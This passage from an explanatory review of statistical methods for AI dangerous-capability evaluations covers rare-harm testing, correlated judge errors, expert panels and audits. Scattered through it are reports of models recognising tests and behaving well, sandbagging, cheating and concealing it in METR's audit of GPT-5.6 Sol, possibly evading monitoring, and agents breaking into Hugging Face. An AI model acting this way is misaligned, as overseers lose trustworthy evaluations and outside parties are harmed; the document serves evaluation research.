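| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The 59% is the share of risky models that would pass the test. The share of passing models that are risky is a different figure. It equals one minus the negative predictive value, so it also depends on the base rate.

### Why similar prompts count for less

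These calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial, but testers often write a few templates and produce many variations of each. If a model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the others, so the later ones add little evidence.

Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 274. The upper limit on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the effective sample size is only about 153. Kaur recommends using this adjustment as an approximation and modelling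 the correlation directly when it is large.

Sampling several responses to each prompt raises the same problem. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

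Adding more prompts also can't make up for using the wrong kind. A model that gives no harmful responses to the test prompts could still have any harm rate on different prompts, unless there is some reason to think it treats them alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots, and found that prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But most of those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent the prompts of attackers, which matter most here.

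### A sharp test against a large one

The likelihood ratio depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀ as well as on the number of trials. Suppose a team of experts who attack a model for several days would succeed 90% of the time if the model is risky and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence if a risky model produced harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000.

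The strength of a failure as evidence that a model is acceptable also depends on how often the experts succeed against acceptable models. If they succeeded against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.15, or 0.67. Five independent failures would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Readers therefore need both success rates, and developers that report only how often an attack succeeds against risky models leave out the other.

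In this kind of test, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply. A second trial would mean starting again, preferably with someone else.

Even separate campaigns can fail for the same reason. Three failures by the first team would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.001 if the campaigns were independent. But if there is a 10% chance that a risky model would recognise all three as tests and behave well throughout, the ratio is about 0.14, which makes the evidence a hundred times weaker. Further campaigns won't help if the model recognises those too. Kaur makes a similar point more generally, and warns that a q₁ measured on a cooperative control would overstate the value of the test.

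### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

How small the likelihood ratio has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. A developer that wants to minimise expected cost should release the model only if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the requirement is:

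likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

The more likely a model is to be dangerous, the more clean prompts developers need to justify releasing it. Suppose a dangerous release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, and the prior odds are even. The likelihood ratio must then be 0.01 or less, which takes 9,204 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A prior probability of 5% would lower that number to about 3,300, and a prior of 80% would raise it to about 12,000.

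A ratio of 100 seems low for a release that could kill thousands of people, but raising it to 10,000 only doubles the number of prompts, to about 18,400, because that number grows with the logarithm of the ratio, L. Dividing the harm rate of concern by 100 multiplies the number of prompts by 100. The required size of the test therefore depends much less on how bad a disaster would be than on how rare the harmful responses are.

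Kaur had to assume the harm rates, because developers publish few estimates for frontier models. Kaur also compares a risky model with one that is half as harmful, which makes clean runs look weaker than some other comparisons would. Against a model that never responds harmfully, reducing the odds tenfold at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 2,300 prompts, not 4,602. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the central result was in print by 1983. The paper's contribution is to apply that result to AI safety claims, which is useful because developers can do the calculation before they run a test.

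Kaur's strongest conclusion is that some harms are too rare for any practical benchmark to test for. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds of elevated risk when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of weapons assistance is this rare, but the result gives a statistical reason for the judgement in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

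### Forecasting from the most revealing prompts

A possible reply is that testers can estimate the risk of a harmful response without waiting for one. Counting responses as harmful or harmless discards information about how close each prompt came to producing harm. A prompt that would produce harm once in 1,000 attempts is much more worrying than one that would do so once in a billion, but a single attempt at either will probably look clean.

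In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to predict failures they had not yet seen. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to grow predictably with the size of the set. If p is that highest probability, −ln(p) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

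Suppose the most revealing of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the most revealing of 1,000 prompts has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln(p) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 5.2 for 10,000 prompts and 3.9 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.6% and 2%. The researchers fitted their trend to the ten most revealing prompts in each test set.

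They tested this on older Claude models with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were within that range and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but a clean run on 900 prompts would have provided no forecast.

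For most of this work, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This is quick because it doesn't require sampling any responses, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate the probability that a model would give any harmful response. They made a model less safe by altering its internal activity, sampled responses from the altered version, and weighted each response by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one.

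Suppose 200 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and each was 4,000 times less likely in the original. The estimated harm rate of the original is (200 / 500) / 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. Testers sampling the original directly would usually see no harmful responses in 500. The method generally matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

The same study shows why one response per prompt is too few. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Some of the responses counted as harmful could be mistakes by the model that judged them. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even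 if every response were harmless. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so a uniform error rate that high can't explain the results.

Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the harm rate by several orders of magnitude. One request had a harm rate below one in a million for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, but the highest estimated rate among 25 rewordings was 19%. Testing paraphrases may therefore be less redundant than it looks, since a clean result for one wording is weak evidence about the others.

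They then used their estimates to predict the worst harm rate among unseen prompts, with good results. But they had randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of one they had already measured. Predicting the effect of a new kind of request would be harder.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often a model produces rare harmful responses without building an unsafe model. Their method pauses the original model partway through its responses, copies those that seem to be heading towards harm, and reduces the weight of each copy to keep the final estimate unbiased. They note that direct sampling may need about a million responses to measure an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and say research on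 such rare events is at an early stage.

These methods address Kaur's limit well for estimating how often a model will respond harmfully to a known kind of prompt, but they still need representative prompts. Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts after release would come from the same source as the test prompts, made forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. The methods also can't establish that a capability is absent, since a model that hides an ability in tests may have misleadingly low elicitation probabilities too.

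### Estimates that lag behind rising danger

These calculations concern a single AI model, but developers test a series of models with rising capabilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this process. It places danger on a single scale, with tests spread along it. A test never detects a level of danger that the AI has not reached, and it may miss a level that the AI has reached. The estimated danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

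If the tests have a constant detection rate k per unit of danger, the probability that they have detected the crossing of a threshold is:

1 − e^(−k × distance past the threshold)

A rate of 2 gives an 86% chance of detecting the crossing by the time the AI is one unit past the threshold, and a rate of 0.5 gives a 39% chance. The estimate also tends to fall short of the true danger by about 1/k, where k is the rate. That is half a unit at a rate of 2 and two units at a rate of 0.5. Bova and colleagues call this shortfall bias, and the delay in detecting a crossing is the lag.

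One simulation used a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. In some scenarios, testers had built very few tests for levels above 6.

| Quality of testing | Average lag when testers detect the crossing | Chance that they never detect it |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 0.5 steps | Close to zero |
| Low throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
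| High up to level 6, then very low | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Low up to level 6, then very low | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The average lag can be misleading because it leaves out crossings that are never detected. In the last row, it falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 even though testing has become worse. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the point where testing dropped off, the chance of missing a crossing rose above 80%, while the average lag was still only about one step.

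In another simulation, competition between developers reduced spending on new tests over time. The early tests were good, and at first the estimates moved closer to the true danger. Later the AI moved beyond the range those tests covered, and the estimates quickly fell further below the true danger. Someone who saw only the early results would have become more confident in the tests shortly before they stopped working.

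Such a decline would worsen the base-rate problem. If a test's sensitivity fell from 80% to 50% while the share of capable models rose from 5% to 50%, the share of negative results that were correct would fall from 99% to 64%.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who spend everything near the current level will be unprepared for a sudden jump. If they spend everything on tests for more severe dangers, they won't see the danger rising towards that level and may conclude they have plenty of time.

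This is sensible advice, but the simulations can't show how large the real lags are. Bova and colleagues chose the detection rates for illustration and say they would be difficult to infer from real tests. They also assume that danger has a single dimension and that tests never raise false alarms. If tests did raise false alarms, the estimate could be too high as well as too low, and a developer under pressure to release a model might dismiss a correct warning as another false alarm.

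## Reaching a verdict when no reference label exists

Bova and colleagues had to choose detection rates for their simulations because nobody has a definitive test to measure real rates against. Doctors have a similar problem with conditions such as dementia and heart failure, which no single test can definitively diagnose. They may combine several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, ask a panel of experts, or estimate each test's error rates from how often the tests agree.

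### Composites and panels

A composite reference standard combines the results of several tests using a rule fixed in advance, such as "positive if any test is positive". *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) explains that the rule should leave out the test under evaluation, because otherwise researchers would partly be checking that test against itself.

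*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) points out that adding tests to a composite can make it less accurate. Suppose three tests each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent. A rule that labels a model capable if any test is positive will catch 99.2% of capable models but clear only 72.9% of the others. Among 1,000 models, 100 of them capable, it will label 343 as capable, and 244 of those labels will be wrong. A new test that was right about every model would agree with only 99 of the 343 positive labels, so it would seem to have a sensitivity of 29%.

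According to *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015), this rule is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if none of its component tests raises false alarms and the combined verdict's errors are independent of those of the test being evaluated. Cyber tests nearly meet the first condition because a verified break-in is hardly ever a false alarm, so it is reasonable to call a model capable if it succeeds at any one of several attacks. A high score on a set of biology questions is much weaker evidence that a model could help cause harm, so the same rule would label too many models dangerous. Requiring all three tests to be positive would prevent most false alarms but catch only 51% of capable models.

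Unlike a fixed rule, a panel of experts can interpret each result in the light of the others. But its verdict is more subjective, and medical researchers often say little about how their panels reached one. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies and found that 67 left out key information about the panel. Only 29 explained what happened when members disagreed. Researchers can easily check a panel's consistency by having it judge some cases again without seeing its first verdicts, but only 17 studies reported any measure of agreement.

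Panels are also open to incorporation bias, which arises when the experts see the result of the test their verdict will be used to check. If biologists know a model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test when they judge how dangerous the model is, their verdict can't show whether the test is accurate. Bertens and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which the panel gives one verdict before seeing the score and another after. AI developers could easily do the same, and the difference between the two verdicts would show how much the score had influenced the experts.

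### Estimating error rates from agreement

Latent class analysis treats the truth as unknown and looks for the base rate and error rates that best explain the observed results. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough if researchers use both on two populations. In each population, the share of people who test positive on both is:

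base rate × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

The share of people who test positive on both tests is the sum of the true cases that both tests catch and the healthy people for whom both raise a false alarm. Similar equations give the shares for the other three outcomes. Because the four shares add up to 100%, one population provides only three independent figures for five unknowns: the base rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. A second population with a different base rate provides three more figures and adds only one unknown, its base rate. With six figures and six unknowns, researchers can usually solve the equations if they assume that the tests do better than chance.

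Hui and Walter tried this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test:

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on both | 14 | 887 |
| Positive on Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Positive on Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Negative on both | 528 | 367 |

Without using a definitive diagnosis, they estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These miss rates were close to those in an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, in which the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

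The method requires each test to be equally accurate in both populations. For AI, the two populations might be last year's models and this year's. But this year's models may be better at recognising when they are being tested, which could change the tests' sensitivity.

The method also requires conditional independence. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of livestock tests, explains that if you know an animal's true status, the result of one test should not change what you expect from the other. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests that depend on the same immune reaction, so a patient who didn't react to one might not react to the other. The culture results suggest that this did little harm to their estimates, but AI developers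 have no equivalent of a culture to check against.

### Tests that fail together

Suppose three tests each miss 20% of capable models. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same model only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose a shared cause, such as poor elicitation, makes all three tests miss the same 15% of capable models. Each test can still miss 20% overall if it independently misses about 6% of the remaining models. But all three will now miss the same model just over 15% of the time, almost 19 times as often.

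This makes a set of negative results much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. Suppose the prior probability that the model is capable is 50%, and each test independently clears 90% of incapable models. Three negative results would lower that probability to about 1% if the misses were independent, but only to about 17% with the shared cause.

Latent class analysis can't correct for this if it assumes that the tests err independently. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models have the capability and that, for simplicity, the tests never raise false alarms. The shared cause hides the same 75 of the 500 from every test. Those 75 get the same results as models without the capability, so the analysis counts them as incapable. It puts the base rate at 42.5% instead of 50%, and each test's sensitivity at 94% instead of 80%. These estimates fit the data perfectly, and testing more models in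 the same way wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Even when shared failures leave traces in the data, the usual checks often attribute them to the wrong tests. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same cases. An analysis that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of those two by a median of about 9 percentage points. Standard checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the datasets, but they identified the right pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other pair 50% to 65% of the time. This happened because the analysis had usually adjusted its estimates to fit the two tests that agreed most, so the mismatch with the data appeared elsewhere.

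*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) recommends a check of this kind before anyone assumes that AI judges err independently. The check is worth doing, but passing it would be only weak evidence that they do. Researchers can also build dependence into the analysis, although Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that statistical models that assume different kinds of dependence can all fit the data well and still give different error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows any form of dependence between AI models' errors, but the data then no longer determine a single answer.

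There is good evidence that AI models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of statements were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. By the design-effect formula, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Some items were ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found about the same lack of independence when the models compared pairs of chatbot replies.

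Stronger models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective size from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But this added independence didn't make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy. The mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

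*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

All four studies measured mistakes on harmless tasks and used different models as judges. A developer's capability tests all examine the same model, often in the same harness, so shared failures are probably more common among them.

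### Evidence with different causes of error

A developer can learn more by adding a test that would fail for a different reason than by adding another of the same kind.

| Evidence | Main reasons it could miss a capability |
|---|---|
| Question sets | Refusals, poor prompts, sandbagging |
| Long tasks with tools | Weak harness, small budget, sandbagging |
| Further training on the task | Poor demonstrations, too few successes to reward |
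| Trials with people | Unskilled users, too few participants |
| Incidents | Nobody tried, safeguards worked, nobody noticed |

Two question sets that use the same prompts share nearly all their causes of error. A question set and a test run after further training share fewer causes, because training can overcome both a poor prompt and many kinds of sandbagging. In a trial with people, participants may find ways of using the model that the testers missed, but if the model refuses dangerous requests, it will probably refuse the participants too.

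Veterinary researchers made a similar judgement in *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. They allowed for dependence between two antibody tests, because both measured the same biological process, but treated them as independent of two tests that looked for the bacterium itself.

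But even tests that work in different ways can share a cause of error. Okkaoglu and colleagues point out that every test for a disease may be less sensitive in mild cases. Similarly, a model that is barely capable of an attack may fail a question set, a long task and a trial with novices because its ability is unreliable. Combining different kinds of evidence therefore guards least against error for models near the threshold, which developers find hardest to classify.

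### Checking experts on questions with known answers

Some important quantities can never be observed directly, such as the probability that a particular kind of attacker would succeed with a model's help. Developers can ask experts to estimate them, but then they need a way to decide whether to trust the experts' estimates.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes two tests that any reliable panel should pass. The panel should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence. Lorenz and Fritz also count agreement with other panels as support, but they don't reject a panel for disagreeing, since experts can be wrong.

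Lorenz and Fritz applied these tests to panels of AI models using the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's views, and then revise their own. This normally takes months with human experts. To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's result on a cyber benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' results. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the other agents' average result gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

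The panels also responded to evidence. On two of the three benchmarks, their predictions were worse than useless without the names of the agents and the benchmark, and very accurate with them. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, so a panel that knew only which models had a good reputation might have passed too. Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting the success of a real attack, because the panel can see how similar agents scored. Passing both tests is therefore a minimum requirement, as Lorenz and Fritz accept.

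Human panels need the same checks. In one study that Lorenz and Fritz used for comparison, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely people were to develop working malware with the help of models of varying ability. The panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, so at least one panel must have been substantially wrong, but nobody can say which. The forecasts that virologists made for Active Site's laboratory trial could be checked against its results, and they proved far too high. A developer who wants virologists to set a danger threshold could first ask them to predict the results of several such trials, then give more weight to those whose predictions are most accurate.

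Agreement within a panel can also make its estimates look more certain than they are. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one AI model several expert personas, discussion reduced the average difference between the personas' estimates from 2.4 points to 0.5. The difference between panels using different AI models hardly changed, from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round estimates and from disagreements between models rather than from the final consensus.

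### Acting as if a capability were present

If no method gives a convincing verdict, a developer can still make a precautionary classification, treating the model as having a dangerous capability because the developer can't rule it out.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry and added the corresponding safeguards, although it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it took the same approach to cyber capability with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

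The rule exists because leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do far more harm than putting needless safeguards on a harmless one, so even a small probability of danger can justify them. The rule also changes the effect of a poor test. A test that can't detect a capability leads to fewer safeguards if developers need proof of danger before they act, but it should lead to more if they need proof of safety, as long as they recognise how poor the test is.

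A precautionary verdict can't be used to check a test, because a model can receive one without having the capability. Suppose a developer treats 20 models as High because each has a 5% chance of having the capability. On average, one of them will have it. A perfect test would flag that one and clear the other 19, but someone who took the classifications as the truth would conclude that the test had a sensitivity of 5%. The classification also usually depends on the test results, so comparing the two would be circular. And if the safeguards work, nobody can observe what the model would have done without them.

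The rule also has drawbacks. Safeguards may block legitimate virologists and security researchers, and a developer that has already added them has less reason to find out whether they were necessary. Taken literally, the rule would apply indefinitely, because a developer can almost never rule out a capability completely.

In practice, developers add safeguards at one level of danger because they can't rule out the capability, while arguing that the model lacks the capability for the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. It also concluded that the model did not need the safeguards for the next level up. In June 2026, the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5 said that the model without safeguards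 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's verdicts on the two levels need very different support. If the cautious verdict on Opus 4 was wrong, the main downside was needless safeguards. A verdict that a model is below the higher threshold means that the model lacks a capability, so it depends on the assumption that a capable model would have passed the tests.

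Evidence can later confirm a precautionary verdict, as it did for OpenAI's model Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. In September, it designated the model Critical based on attacks Astra had successfully carried out. Testers could therefore use Astra as a positive control for cheaper cyber tests, at least for similar attacks.

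### Incidents as late evidence

An incident can show that a capability exists after tests have failed to settle the question. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the target was a real company, so the evidence didn't depend on how realistic a practice network was. There was also no human attacker who might have succeeded without the models. Misuse cases are harder to interpret because a criminal who used a chatbot might have done just as well with a search engine.

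Somebody has to notice an incident and trace it to a model before it can count as evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, the company found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents had probably been responsible. A smaller victim might never have noticed the attack, or have blamed human hackers. If someone uses a model to plan a biological attack and then gives up, there may be nothing to notice.

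The number of known incidents also depends on how many people try and how well the safeguards work. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model in a year. Safeguards stop 95% of them, the model is capable enough for 10% of the rest to succeed, and investigators trace 40% of the successes to the model. That leaves two known incidents. The next year's model is twice as capable, so 20% of unblocked attempts succeed, but better safeguards stop 99% of the 1,000 attempts. That leaves two successes and, on average, fewer than one known incident. Someone who judged the models by their incidents would conclude that the more capable one was less dangerous, which is true only while the safeguards last. If someone stole the newer model's weights and removed its safeguards, the same 1,000 attempts would produce 200 successes.

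Incidents can still help developers check their tests. After a break-in, developers can look up how the model involved scored on earlier cyber tests, or rerun them, and count a miss for any test that cleared the model. But the known cases are a biased sample, as in partial verification. They probably include too many models whose abilities were obvious, so a test that would have caught all of them could still miss a model whose damage goes unnoticed.

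## What the designs used to audit frontier models can show

Incidents come too late to guide a decision about release, so developers and outside auditors have to rely on tests. The main test designs use different reference labels, are biased in different directions and support different claims.

| Design | Reference label | Main bias and its direction | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
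| Question benchmark | Experts' answer key | Overstates danger if real work needs skills that questions can't test, though refusals lower scores | The model answers questions of this kind as well as the experts tested |
| Agent task under strong elicitation | A check that the task succeeded, such as a working exploit | Understates ability, because better elicitation is usually possible | The model can do this task, at this cost |
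| Comparison of models under a shared harness | The same scoring rule for every model | Favours whichever models the harness happens to suit | One model outperforms another in this setup |
| Auditing game | A trait that researchers planted | Probably overstates how often auditors would find a natural trait | The method can find, or can miss, this kind of planted trait |
| Human trial | Results of people randomly assigned to work with or without the model | Usually understates the effect, because participants lack practice and newer models have appeared by the time of publication | The model changed these people's success rate on these tasks by an amount within a stated range |

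Developers often use the cheap designs to decide which models need the expensive ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which a developer first compares a new model with an older one already judged safe. If that doesn't settle the matter, the developer tests for specific bottleneck skills, and if no bottleneck remains, it simulates the threat with people. This saves a lot of money, but it is a form of partial verification, because a model that wrongly passes the first comparison never reaches the later tests and the mistake goes undiscovered. The Forum notes that developers may also run human trials outside the sequence to check their assumptions. Those trials would catch some of these errors if they included models that had passed.

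### Ceilings and fair comparisons

In May 2026, OpenAI published guidance for outside evaluators that separates two aims that are easy to confuse. An evaluator may want to know a model's ceiling, the best performance anyone could plausibly get from it, or may want to know which of two models is better under equal conditions. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks:

| | Success in a shared harness | Success in the best harness found for each |
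|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 60% |
| New model | 40% | 80% |

Both columns are accurate. The older model does better when both models have the same tools, but the newer model is more useful to an attacker who builds the right harness for it. A developer that had judged the older model safe and looked only at the shared-harness results would clear the newer model, even though it is more dangerous.

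OpenAI wants evaluators who make a claim about a model's capability ceiling to justify their choice of harness. To compare models fairly, it wants them to fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and to choose one harness or a small set in advance. Evaluators can also compare models that each have their own optimised harness, but they should label the result as a comparison of whole systems.

The guidance treats tests of safeguards separately because they require the evaluator to match a particular attacker. Simple prompts may make safeguards look stronger than they are against an expert, while an unrealistically large budget may exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is.

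OpenAI wrote this guidance for people who evaluate OpenAI. That doesn't make the advice wrong. Strong elicitation tends to raise a model's danger scores, which is against the company's interest when it wants to release the model. But OpenAI also sells capable models, and its request that evaluators run at least a baseline in Codex favours its own product. The guidance is almost entirely about method. It doesn't cover who should choose the evaluator, who may publish the findings, or what should happen if the evaluator and developer disagree.

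### An outside audit of GPT-5.6 Sol

For an audit of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), OpenAI provided access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, evidently one with fewer restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning traces. OpenAI supplied a guide to its Codex harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used its own set of software tasks. Its report doesn't mention further training of the model or state how long the audit took.

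METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that this review was only to protect confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the audit as "robust formal oversight".

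The main measurement, Sol's time horizon, failed because the model cheated so often. Excluding the cheated runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the estimate of 71 hours had a 95% interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The difficulty extends beyond Sol. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models, described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

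METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, since a model close to the trend is unlikely to be able to replace a whole research staff. But METR's own tests contributed little to it. The benchmark scores came from the company under audit, and METR could have used the trend without special access.

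Each condition of the audit weakens a particular claim:

| Condition | Claim it weakens |
|---|---|
| No reported training of the model on the tasks | The model was not hiding an ability |
| No reported duration | A longer search would have found nothing more |
| Access to the finished model, not to earlier versions | The model was safe while OpenAI was developing it |
| Benchmark scores from OpenAI | Sol was not far ahead of other models |
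| OpenAI's right to approve the report | METR would have been able to publish an unfavourable finding |

The access METR did get was valuable. The railfree version made refusals a less likely explanation for failures, and METR observed the model reasoning about its test environment, which it might have missed if it had seen only final answers.

METR also drew some reassurance from Sol's visible misbehaviour. It argued that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing what it had done, it would probably catch more worrying tendencies too. This is fair evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works on obvious cases, but it may be weak evidence that it works on subtle ones. METR accepts that future models might learn to evade the monitoring, and that an ordinary audit before release could not detect this.

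The restriction to finished models also matters for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have prevented it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to work inside developers, but the timing of the break-in supports the argument.

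### From published scores to conclusions

Most readers know these tests only through developers' reports. In 2025, critics complained that the reports often gave high scores and then a reassuring conclusion, without explaining how the scores supported it. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and the company thought the fourth was nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but couldn't yet do so. It didn't explain which results would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests related to weapons, with no human scores for comparison.

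The critics also argued that weak elicitation led developers to underestimate their models, and that outsiders couldn't tell by how much. When Google DeepMind recalculated the score on its one test of AI research to allow several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

System cards from late 2026 address some of these complaints. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a threshold for each of its four tests for the Critical level in biology, so readers can see which scores would have counted against the company's verdict, though not whether the thresholds are right. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 explains which weaknesses led the company to conclude that the model couldn't help make novel weapons. But Anthropic's later tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 drew the same complaint about unexplained thresholds as the 2025 reports.

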